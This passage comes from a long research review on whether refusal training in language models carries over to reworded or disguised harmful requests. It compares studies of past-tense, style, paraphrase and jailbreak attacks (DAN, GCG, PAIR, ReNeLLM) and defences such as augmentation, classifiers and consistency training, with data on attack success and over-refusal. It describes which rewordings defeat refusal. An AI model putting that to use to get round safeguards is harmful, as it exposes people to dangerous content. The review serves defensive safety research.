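| Past question | 86% | 58% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% | 0.21 |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 85% | 8% | 0.06 |

Averaged over the seven forms other than commands, the attack success rate was 70 per cent without safety data, 47 per cent with safety data containing only commands, and 10 per cent with all eight forms, so the overall transferred share is 0.38. A copy trained on a single form might have a lower rate on that form than the copy trained on all eight, which would reduce the share. But even if direct training brought every rate to zero, the share would be 0.33.

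Training on varied grammatical forms clearly improved refusal for those forms. But Klerings and colleagues didn't train a copy with one form left out, so the experiment can't show whether safety data in seven forms would make refusal hold for the eighth. They tested the mixed copy on new requests, but only in forms it had been trained on. The same language model, given the same instructions, also wrote both the training and test versions, so they may share phrasing that a person's rewording would lack.

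Adding forms also turned commands from the safest form, at zero, into the least safe, at 23 per cent. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the mixed safety data contained fewer harmful commands, while the other 99 per cent of the training data still consisted mostly of commands that the model learned to carry out. All three copies scored similarly on four tests of general ability, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

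The instruction data for three families of open models was similarly biased towards commands, which made up between 59 and 87 per cent of prompts at different stages of training. The safety portions for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were more balanced, yet both families still had the weakness. Klerings and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the data, but that explanation seems inconsistent with their own experiment. If ordinary commands teach a model to comply with commands, these models should have been weakest on commands, as the mixed copy was, but they were not.

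They regard the experiment mainly as evidence that unbalanced data can cause the problem, and they don't present grammatical variety as a general solution. They argue that any dataset will have some bias and that nobody knows every misleading cue a model might connect with refusal.

### What it costs to cover one tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reported that changing the tense of a harmful request was often enough to get past refusal in leading models of the time. They then tried to fix this in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They kept these examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations mixed in, from about 900 to about 19,300.

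The table shows how many harmful requests in the past tense received a harmful answer in at least one of 20 attempts, and how many of 100 harmless requests on similar topics the model refused.

| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

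The fine-tuned models were tested on 50 requests that were not in the training data, while the 74 per cent figure comes from all 100 requests. This difference in test sets is too small to explain the improvement. Fine-tuning works for the tense it covers, but reducing the attack success rate from 24 per cent to zero raised over-refusal from 6 to 22 per cent.

Fine-tuning may have increased refusals of harmless requests more than this test shows. The harmless requests in the test were commands, so it doesn't measure how often the models refused harmless questions about the past, such as a student's question about how a historical fraud worked. This training seems most likely to affect those questions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also didn't test the future tense after fine-tuning. They did test the original present-tense requests, but the model had answered none of those before fine-tuning,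 so the experiment gives no transferred share.

They propose that refusal carries over between languages because models represent the same idea similarly in each, whereas different tenses need distinct representations. The later work on sentence forms only partly supports this. A model must represent tense somewhere to answer correctly, but the classifier trained on commands worked about as well on past-tense questions. Sentence form may affect the link between harm and refusal rather than the representation of harm.

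### Asking for a poem, a list or a news story

A request can also specify the style of the answer, for example by asking for a list or a poem. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, took 2,134 harmful requests from seven existing test sets and removed any wording about style that was irrelevant to the harm. Of the 36 models they tested, 32 answered more of the requests with the style wording than without it. Removing words can leave an awkward fragment that no longer clearly asks for anything, and this alone might make models answer less often. But in a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues added style instructions to 50 bare descriptions of harmful aims, and the average rate of answering still rose for each of six styles, by 1.5 to 29 points.

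Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. After Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless requests for lists, it answered more harmful requests, especially those that asked for lists. The same happened with poems. The model had seen many helpful answers to requests for a certain style, and few or no refusals. Paraphrasing the request for a list preserved much of the effect, so the model wasn't responding only to a fixed phrase.

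Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples to 10,000 fine-tuning examples and rewrites the safety examples to ask for the same style as the rest. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B changed in each style after fine-tuning. The "ordinary" safety examples came from Bianchi and colleagues and had mixed styles. The "paraphrased" ones were reworded to imitate the fine-tuning data, following an earlier method.

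| Style of the fine-tuning data and test | No safety data | Ordinary | Paraphrased | Matched style | Transferred share, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 | 0.99 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −2.4 | −8.4 | 0.85 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 | 0.72 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | +7.3 | −8.2 | 0.70 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 | 0.56 |
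| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −4.9 | −34.0 | 0.43 |

The transferred share is the benefit of ordinary safety data as a fraction of the benefit of matched safety data, which counts as direct training. Over all six styles, it is 0.69 for this model, 0.52 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-3B. These figures may somewhat overestimate transfer to an unseen style, because the ordinary examples were varied and could include a few requests for poems or lists.

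Fifty ordinary refusals therefore prevented much of the damage, but sometimes a lot remained. Even with them, training Llama on poems raised the rate at which it answered harmful requests for poems by 16.6 points. Paraphrasing the safety examples did no better on those requests, and did slightly worse on average across the six styles. Rewording a refusal example evidently doesn't guarantee that it covers the relevant cue.

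Matching the style works, but a developer has to know the style in advance. That is realistic when adapting a model to write news stories, but much less so when defending against whatever style an attacker chooses. The advantage over ordinary safety data was also smaller with two real instruction datasets, which contain many styles. It ranged from 0.6 to 5.8 points depending on the model and dataset.

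### Styles left out of the safety data

In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues tested whether the protection extends to other styles. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either news stories or legal documents, using seven approaches to safety. They measured the change in the model's attack success rate, in percentage points, on the original harmful requests and on average over all six styles.

| Approach to safety | News: original requests | News: six styles | Legal: original requests | Legal: six styles |
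|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | +1.6 | +52.3 | +56.3 |
| Ordinary safety examples | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Paraphrased safety examples | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Safety instruction added only during use | −0.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Freezing layers related to safety | +0.3 | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Limiting changes to the start of responses | −0.1 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| Matched safety examples | −0.6 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

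Matched examples have the best figure in every column, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the method remains robust on unseen styles. It also beat ordinary safety examples on a measure of answer quality across the styles. But it was safer than ordinary examples by at most 0.6 points. After training on news stories, even the model with no safety measure changed by less than 2 points, so there was hardly any damage to prevent. The large increases after legal training without any safety measure look inconsistent with the other rows. Adding an instruction only when using the model, without changing the training, apparently removed the whole problem.

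The six-style average also includes the style used in fine-tuning. The main experiment measured that style separately, apparently on the same models, so it is possible to estimate the average for the other five. With ordinary safety examples and training on news stories, it is

$$\frac{6\times(-1.0)-4.5}{5}=-2.1\text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives −0.3 points for matched examples. After legal training, the figures are −3.0 for ordinary examples and −0.1 for matched ones. By this calculation, ordinary safety examples would have done slightly better on unseen styles, as one might expect if matching narrows the safety data.

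However, for news training with no safety examples, the calculation gives −4.9 points, which would be better than both. That contradicts the earlier finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the attack success rate across styles. The two experiments probably differ in a way that makes this subtraction unreliable. Averages for the five unseen styles alone would settle the question.

### Training on paraphrases and testing on something else

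The most direct tests of paraphrase augmentation use models that judge text rather than chat models that refuse requests. One such model is a reward model, which scores responses, and developers use those scores to train chat models. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on responses and their paraphrases, then tested them with 28 types of alteration, including misspellings, encodings and irrelevant added text.

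They compared ordinary augmentation with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. With the penalty, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde y))^2\big]$$

Here R(x, y) is the model's score for response y to prompt x, s is the score in the training data, ỹ is the paraphrase of y, and α, set to 10, sets the penalty's strength. Ordinary augmentation replaces the second term with (R(x, ỹ) − s)², so each version must match s separately.

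The safety part of the test checks whether the reward model ranks the right response above the wrong one, for example a refusal above a harmful answer.

| Safety test | Standard training | Paraphrase augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered text | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy lost on paraphrases | 11.8 points | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Accuracy lost on other alterations | 9.1 points | 7.4 points | 5.8 points |
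| Accuracy on all altered text | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

Augmentation removed about 80 per cent of the loss on paraphrases but only 19 per cent of the loss on other alterations, where the penalty removed 36 per cent. These figures overstate even this modest transfer, because the loss shrank partly as accuracy on unaltered text fell. Both methods made the reward model less accurate on altered text as a whole than standard training did.

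The results were better outside safety. For ordinary conversations, accuracy on altered text rose from 78.3 per cent to 80.8 with augmentation and 82.6 with the penalty. Wu and colleagues point out that their training data didn't explicitly include safety examples, which may explain the difference. The experiment is therefore better evidence on whether general training on paraphrases helps with safety than on the effect of paraphrasing safety data.

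In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a language model to paraphrase responses. They trained six guard models, which judge whether a response is safe, to give all versions of a response similar scores. They tested the models on four styles left out of training, including legal language and pirate talk, and measured the share of responses for which at least one rewording changed the verdict between safe and unsafe. The table gives averages over the six models.

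| Original verdict | Ordinary paraphrases, before → after | Unseen styles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe | 52% → 9% | 48% → 23% |
| Uncertain | 56% → 30% | 85% → 70% |
| Confidently safe | 0.5% → 0.3% | 18% → 16% |

Transfer to the unseen styles was partial. Of the 18 results, one for each combination of model and verdict type, 14 improved and four got worse. Three of those four involved responses that the model had confidently judged safe.

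Sorting responses by the model's own verdict also complicates the comparison, because training changes the scores and can move responses from one group to another. A guard model can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by labeling every version of a harmful response safe. But Pinneri and Louizos found that accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six models. They warn that the training paraphrases and the test styles may share some wording habits, and call for tests with rewordings written by people.

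### Natural variation compared with encodings

Refusal seems to transfer more dependably across ordinary English forms than across Long and colleagues' respellings. The overall transferred share was 0.38 for sentence forms and between 0.42 and 0.69 for styles, compared with an average of 0.29 for respellings. No individual sentence form or style had a negative share, whereas training on one respelling sometimes made refusal worse on others. One likely reason is that the models could already understand all the sentence forms and styles, while training on a respelling may also have improved the model's reading of respelled text.

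The difference between 0.38 and 0.29 is too small to mean much, particularly as the experiments counted failures differently. Klerings and colleagues allowed ten attempts at each request, which can understate improvement. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 20 per cent of attempts before safety training, 10 per cent after training on another form and 1 per cent after direct training. The transferred share for a single attempt is 10/19, or 0.53. If the attempts are independent, the chances of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts are 89, 65 and 10 per cent, and the share falls to 0.30.

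Both kinds of variation gave much lower shares than languages did in Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, where the share was at least 0.78. That experiment used 44 training languages and included harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, whereas the sentence-form experiment used only one form in training. The gap may therefore come from the breadth and balance of the data as much as from any difference between languages and grammar.

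The harmless examples may matter more than whether a form is natural or artificial. Llama became less safe with poems after it learned to answer harmless requests for poems, and the copy trained on all eight sentence forms was weakest on commands, the most common form in its ordinary data. Developers who add variants to their refusal data therefore need to check which forms the model learns to answer from the rest of its data.

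## Does training on many kinds of attack prepare a model for new kinds?

Attackers can put a harmful request inside a fictional scene, add an odd string of characters to it, or combine several such tricks. These attacks are often more than surface transformations, but they still contain the harmful request, and the model should still refuse. Developers often respond by training on a wide mixture of attacks. With images, broad augmentation kept more of its benefit on unfamiliar corruptions than narrow augmentation did, but training on seven respellings gave little protection against an eighth. How much breadth helps with attacks may depend on whether a new attack belongs to a new family or only recombines familiar tricks.

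### Eleven styles for training, nine for testing

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called Egida to study this in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They collected 2,949 harmful requests, sorted them by hand into 27 topics, and rewrote them in 18 attack styles from earlier work and two more that a language model produced.

They used the data to train four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses to the same request. For a request x with a safe response y_s and an unsafe response y_u, the loss is

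$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_u\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model assigns to a response during training, π_0 is the probability it assigned before training, σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. Each model trained only on requests it had answered unsafely, which gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs.

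The training data covered 11 of the 20 styles and left out some of the topics. The nine withheld styles were:

- DAN, a well-known prompt that tells the model to play a character without restrictions
- all seven variants of a set called FuzzLLM
- one of three scenarios from an attack called ReNeLLM.

The other two ReNeLLM scenarios were in the training data, so the third tests a new member of a known family. DAN and FuzzLLM come closer to testing new families. But many of the styles in both the training and test data put the request into a fixed template, and a model could do better on all of them by becoming more likely to refuse requests in such templates. These attacks were also public before the four models came out, so the original developers may already have trained against them.

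The attack success rate on the withheld styles and topics fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. For three of the models, most of this drop came with the first 2,000 pairs.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of styles from one to 12 and the number of topics from one to six. More variety helped in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of pairs mattered more. Refusal did carry over to the withheld styles, but perhaps only because the models became readier to refuse in general. That seems to have happened to Llama-3.1-70B, which became the safest of the four models but also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful. Over-refusal rates stayed fairly stable in the other three.

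### Attacks as combinations of skills

The number of named styles may be a poor measure of how varied the training attacks are, since two styles can rely on the same trick and one style can combine several. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new attacks mostly recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier ones. They used an automated pipeline to extract these skills from 32 attack papers published over two years, then compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills, each described by a language model.

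In its usual form, this kind of compression represents each item as a vector s and approximates it with a few dictionary entries:

$$\min_{D,\,c}\;\|s-Dc\|_2^2+\lambda\|c\|_1$$

The columns of D are the dictionary entries, and c holds their weights. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so each item uses few entries. Suppose the dictionary has two entries, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An attack at (2, 1, 0) is twice the first entry plus the second, so it only recombines known skills. An attack at (1, 0, 3) leaves a remainder of 3 in the third coordinate whatever the weights are, because it uses a skill the dictionary lacks.

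Dabas and colleagues report that a few skills from earlier attacks can explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanation improves steadily as the dictionary of skills grows. This improvement is weak evidence by itself, because adding entries to a dictionary can never make the approximation worse. The size of the part of an attack that the skills leave unexplained is more informative, especially when compared with the unexplained part of ordinary prompts. Published attacks may also resemble each other more than attacks in general do, because researchers build on each other's papers.

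They train models on many combinations of skills instead of individual attacks. They report that this makes models substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several conversation turns, while keeping over-refusal low. They also conclude that covering more skills, and not just adding data, is key. Separating the effect of skill coverage from that of data quantity requires varying the number of skills while keeping the number of training examples the same.

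This conclusion seems to conflict with the Egida result, where volume mattered more than variety. Both could be true if increasing the Egida training styles from one to 12 added few of the skills used in the withheld styles. A new combination of trained skills is an easier test than a new family of attacks. Even if the recombination hypothesis is right, training on varied attacks would not protect a model against an attack built on a new skill.

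### Training on plain harmful requests alone

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the need for varied attacks. Its defence does not change the model's weights. Instead, it is trained to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in the text. The defence has only about 10,000 adjustable numbers. In the smaller of two versions, the training set was 15 harmful requests with refusals and 15 harmless ones with ordinary answers.

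In the main experiment, the harmful examples came equally from three families: plain requests, attacks written by people, and GCG, which adds an automatically optimised string to the request. Obidov and colleagues then repeated the training with all 15 harmful examples from one family. They tested five models on nine types of harmful prompt, including PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request. The table shows the average percentage of these prompts that the five models rejected. The last column shows how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful.

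| Harmful training examples | Plain | Written by people | GCG | PAIR | All nine types | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 90% | 57% | 70% | 49% | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain only | 99% | 94% | 96% | 94% | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Written by people only | 100% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 99% | 94% | 98% | 92% | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three families | 100% | 89% | 98% | 92% | 96.6% | 10.1% |

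Training on plain requests did almost exactly as well as training on three attack families. Measured against training on the target family itself, the transferred share from plain requests is 0.89 for attacks written by people and 0.91 for GCG. The plain training data contained no attacks, so this is transfer to new families.

The choice of examples still matters, because training only on attacks written by people worked best. The mixed set contained just five examples from each family, which may explain why it did worse on those attacks than the plain set did.

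Many of the test attacks were weak, however. The undefended models already rejected 71 per cent of the prompts, and Llama 3.1 rejected more requests with one kind of optimised string attached than without it. Six of the nine types used optimised strings, which leave the original request readable, and one was plain requests with no attack. If refusal depends on a request's meaning, strengthening it on plain requests should be enough to defend against optimised strings. The test had no separate category for encodings or for languages that the models handle badly, so its results don't contradict the poor transfer between respellings.

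The attacks in the main tests were also not adapted to the defence. When Obidov and colleagues ran GCG and PAIR directly against models trained on plain requests, the rejection rate fell to 89 per cent for GCG and 82 per cent for PAIR. The combined average was 85.2 per cent, well above the 59.2 per cent without the defence. They did not run these adaptive tests on models trained on all three families, so augmentation might still help against adaptive attacks.

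Models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples from three families also rejected 96.1 per cent of the attacks, but they helped with only 25 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with about 98 per cent for AttentionSwitch models.

### Broader data against harder attacks

Against stronger attacks, broad data can do much better than simple rewriting. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,000 simply rewritten harmful requests with 3,000 from a method called IMAGINE. IMAGINE first trains a generator to place harmful requests in scenarios that hide their purpose. It then trains six more generators in turn, penalizing each for text too similar to the earlier batches, as measured by a language model's internal representation. Other penalties keep the text harmful and meaningful.

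The table shows attack success rates after direct preference optimisation. "HH" is an existing Anthropic dataset of human preferences between an assistant's responses.

| Model and attack | No extra training | Simple rewriting | IMAGINE | HH | HH and IMAGINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTFuzzer | 76% | 82% | 4% | 34% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 36% | 30% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM | 100% | 98% | 78% | 30% | 14% |
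| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTFuzzer | 100% | 94% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TAP | 48% | 18% | 8% | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 82% |

Simple rewriting hardly helped against GPTFuzzer or ReNeLLM. IMAGINE nearly eliminated two of the attacks on Llama. On Qwen, it had little effect on GPTFuzzer until Liu and colleagues combined it with HH. HH alone protected Llama from ReNeLLM much better than IMAGINE did, so training on data that looks like attacks isn't always the best defense against them.

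IMAGINE also differs from simple rewriting in ways other than breadth. Liu and colleagues designed the first generator to imitate attacks that hide a request's purpose, and they cite ReNeLLM as an example. The test attacks may therefore be new attacks from a family that the training data already represented, and this similarity may explain part of the result. The rates are all multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests only about 50 requests per attack. Scores on general-knowledge questions fell by less than 10 points, but this is weak evidence about over-refusal.

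### Classifiers trained on augmented data

A separate classifier can be trained on many variants without changing how the main model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic with one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. A language model writes harmful and harmless examples, guided by a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The team then adds variants of these examples, made using translation, paraphrasing, known attack techniques and combinations of them.

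They tested the system on attempts to obtain information about chemical weapons. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only attack components and transformations that had not been used to augment the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14 per cent of these attempts on its own and 95 per cent with the classifiers. Adding the classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

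The held-out set included some entirely new attacks and some designed to get past classifiers, so it was harder than a set of recombinations. But excluding exact transformations does not exclude similar ones, as ImageNet-C showed. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the set was not really new to the output classifier, which reads the model's answer. That answer can closely resemble the classifier's training data even when the request takes an unfamiliar form. The 95 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how well augmentation prepared the input classifier for new forms. The team also set the classifiers' thresholds using the attack dataset that the held-out set came from, which could have raised the score slightly.

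Another of their experiments gives better evidence that breadth helps. They fixed the training data at a quarter of the usual amount, varied the number of transformations, and found that classifiers trained on more transformations were generally more robust. The gain can't be due to more data, since the amount was fixed. In other experiments, more data also helped, and larger input classifiers lost less performance on the held-out attacks. They had turned to classifiers partly because fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably generalise, for example from ordinary text to code.

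Human attackers are a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, because they can invent new ones and change them after each failure. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. No submitted attack got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so some of its success probably came from refusing too much. The participants did not attack the later version, which had a low refusal rate.

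The successor system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds a simple linear classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity. With every system set to refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, this classifier was nearly as robust as separate ones, and combining the two kinds improved robustness and reduced the computation needed. The linear classifier was trained on about a quarter of the available examples, and adding more did not help, possibly because the protected model had already mostly learned to relate different forms to the same meaning.

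### Learning from one example of a new attack

Developers can also wait for a new attack to appear and then generate variants of it for training. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six attack strategies. They used a language model to generate up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests, and fine-tuned an input classifier on these attacks along with harmless conversations.

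The attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold on altered versions of those strategies. A filter that searched for text patterns also worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered ones.

Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. The average attack success rate over both kinds of test was 12 per cent without them and about 1.3 per cent with them. Peng and colleagues kept the two training sets the same size by repeating the original examples in the set without variants, so the gain came from having different examples rather than more of them. This agrees with the fixed-data experiment on Anthropic's classifiers. More capable models also wrote more effective variants, and the success rate was about 40 per cent lower with the strongest model than with the weakest.

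None of the altered strategies belonged to a new family. One used an encoding that was not in the observed examples, so it tested a new member of a known family. Another added an encoding to a gradual, multi-turn attack. The classifier had seen multi-turn attacks and other encodings separately, so this was close to a recombination. Even so, the protection is impressive compared with Long and colleagues' results, where small changes to a trained respelling seemed to defeat refusal almost completely. Updating the classifier on five strategies and testing it on the sixth would show whether updating also helps against a new family.

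The classifier's low measured refusal rate on harmless conversations may slightly understate the true rate, because the training and test conversations both came from WildChat. The approach also allows some attacks to succeed before the developer responds. Peng and colleagues argue that it suits threats where each failure does little harm and the developer can spot new attacks quickly, but may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious damage.

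## Does it help to change what is trained rather than add more variants?

With augmentation, a developer has to decide in advance which variants to write. The developer could instead train the model to treat an altered request as it treats the original, train it to reason about a request before answering, or have another model rewrite the request in a standard form. Any of these would be an advance if refusal then held for variants that nobody had listed, and if the method didn't need a different list.

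### Copying the answer to the clean request

When a model already refuses a harmful request in plain wording, consistency training uses that refusal as the training target for altered versions of the request. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried this on Google's Gemma and Gemini models with harmful requests wrapped in extra text, such as a role-play scene.

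Their output-based loss comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues on biased reasoning. For a clean request x and an altered version x̃, it is

$$L_{\text{out}}(\theta)=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)$$

Here y is the response that the original model π_0 gave to the clean request, and π_θ is the model during training. The loss falls as π_θ becomes more likely to give y, token by token, in response to the altered request. This is ordinary augmentation except for where y comes from.

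The activation-based loss compares what happens inside the model:

$$L_{\text{act}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{0,t,l}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The vector h is the model's internal activity at text position t and layer l, and the subscript 0 again means before training. Matching every position made training unstable, so Irpan and colleagues matched only the positions in the ending that both prompts share. This suits wrappers that leave the original words in place. A translation or respelling shares almost no text with the original, so the loss would cover very few positions.

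The training examples were requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, wrapped in role-play scenes, added strings and long lists of harmless requests. Examples were kept only if a model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 per model. The table shows results for two of the five models. "Older model's answers" means training on the same kind of wrapped requests with responses from the previous generation of the model.

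| Model and training target | Harmful answers, ClearHarm | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmless refused, XSTest | Harmless refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no extra training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 10.5% | 1.9% |
| Older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| Own answers (output-based) | 2.9% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Own activity (activation-based) | 52.2% | 24.0% | 18.6% | 4.8% |
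| Gemma 3 27B, no extra training | 76.4% | 55.5% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Older model's answers | 6.1% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 30.1% |
| Own answers (output-based) | 11.0% | 18.4% | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| Own activity (activation-based) | 56.3% | 38.7% | 5.8% | 0.0% |

The most useful comparison is between training on the model's own answers and training on the older model's, because training on the older model's answers is ordinary augmentation. Training on its own answers made Gemini safer but increased over-refusal, while Gemma became slightly less safe and over-refused much less. Changing the target therefore seems to have traded safety against over-refusal, as usual, instead of improving both. The over-refusal tests have only 86 and 105 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. Models trained on their own answers also scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on a test of general knowledge.

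Activation-based training had a weaker effect on these two models, but on the older Gemma 2 27B it cut harmful answers on ClearHarm from 71 to 14 per cent without increasing over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues left harmless requests out of the training data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce over-refusal. Results elsewhere from training with harmless examples make that likely.

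The test prompts behind these figures mix jailbreaks from the training set with unseen ones, and Irpan and colleagues don't score the two groups separately, so none of the figures measures performance on held-out transformations alone. Consistency training spares developers from writing refusals, but Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to design the wrappers. The method also depends on the model refusing the clean request, since a model that answers it would learn to answer the altered version too.

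### Correcting the model's own attempts

Output-based consistency training teaches a model to reproduce a response written before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this makes models memorise the surface forms in the training data. In their version, the model being trained first writes its own response to the altered request. A frozen copy of the original model, which receives the clean request, then scores each token of that response:

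$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),\qquad y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)$$

Training lowers this difference. Suppose the model starts a harmful answer with a word it gives a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives that word 0.01. The difference is log 60, or about 4.1, so training strongly lowers the word's probability. If both give it the same probability, the difference is zero. Qin and colleagues' self-distillation, which worked well across languages, also trained a model to match a copy of itself that was given an easier version of the request.

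Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests set in role-play or fictional scenes and tested them on 100 others. All the prompts used the same attack format, so this is a new-example test, in which only the requests are new. The rate of harmful answers had been between 32 and 38 per cent, and both methods cut it to nearly zero.

In a harder test, Han and colleagues trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Each attacker could make 40 attempts per request and revise them after seeing the replies. It could in principle invent new forms, but it worked from examples in the same role-play format. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded, and the scores on science questions, mathematics problems and following instructions.

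| Model and training | Attack success | Science | Mathematics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 95% | 41% | 89% | 84% |
| Output-based | 17% | 39% | 88% | 45% |
| On-policy | 0% | 43% | 89% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 100% | 57% | 81% | 84% |
| Output-based | 12% | 17% | 57% | 77% |
| On-policy | 1% | 38% | 59% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 94% | 63% | 91% | 74% |
| Output-based | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
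| On-policy | 0% | 58% | 88% | 62% |

On-policy training did better against the attacker than the output-based method did on both Qwen models. The size of the advantage is uncertain because Han and colleagues give conflicting figures for the output-based method. The average success rate of attacks against it is about 10 per cent in their detailed results, 5 per cent in their discussion and 13 per cent in their summary.

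The capability scores do not support the title's claim of "minimal" degradation. Qwen3-8B lost 19 points in science and 22 in mathematics after on-policy training. Output-based training did far more damage to gpt-oss-20b, which could then solve only 7 per cent of the mathematics problems, so its perfect safety score means little. But Han and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the output-based method, which may explain part of the damage. They report no over-refusal rates for the models trained against jailbreaks.

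On-policy training is also slow, because the model has to generate new responses throughout. Training the three models took about 16 hours, compared with 0.3 hours for the output-based method, although the hardware differed.

### Choosing which part of the model to match

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two internal targets. One is the pattern of attention, which determines how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. The other is the activity in the blocks that process each position afterwards, known as MLPs. They averaged the attack success rate over five models:

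| What training matches | WildJailbreak | JBB | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | 23% | 23% | 35% |
| Outputs | 25% | 23% | 36% |
| MLP activity | 23% | 25% | 37% |
| Attention | 25% | 16% | 27% |

The table omits Irpan and colleagues' activation-based loss because Gautam and colleagues report jailbreak figures for it but say elsewhere that they did not test it.

Output matching had almost no effect on average, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. On Gemma 3 27B, Irpan and colleagues reduced harmful answers on ClearHarm from 76 to 11 per cent, while Gautam and colleagues saw a change from 49 to 51 per cent. The later study used different wrappers and far fewer harmful requests (65 to 175 per model), and it trained only a small low-rank correction. Any of these differences might explain the failure, but no experiment has tested them separately. At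 the least, the method needs careful tuning.

Attention matching looks best on average, but it made one model much worse. Qwen3-4B answered 6 per cent of the harmful requests in ClearHarm before this training and 27 per cent after it.

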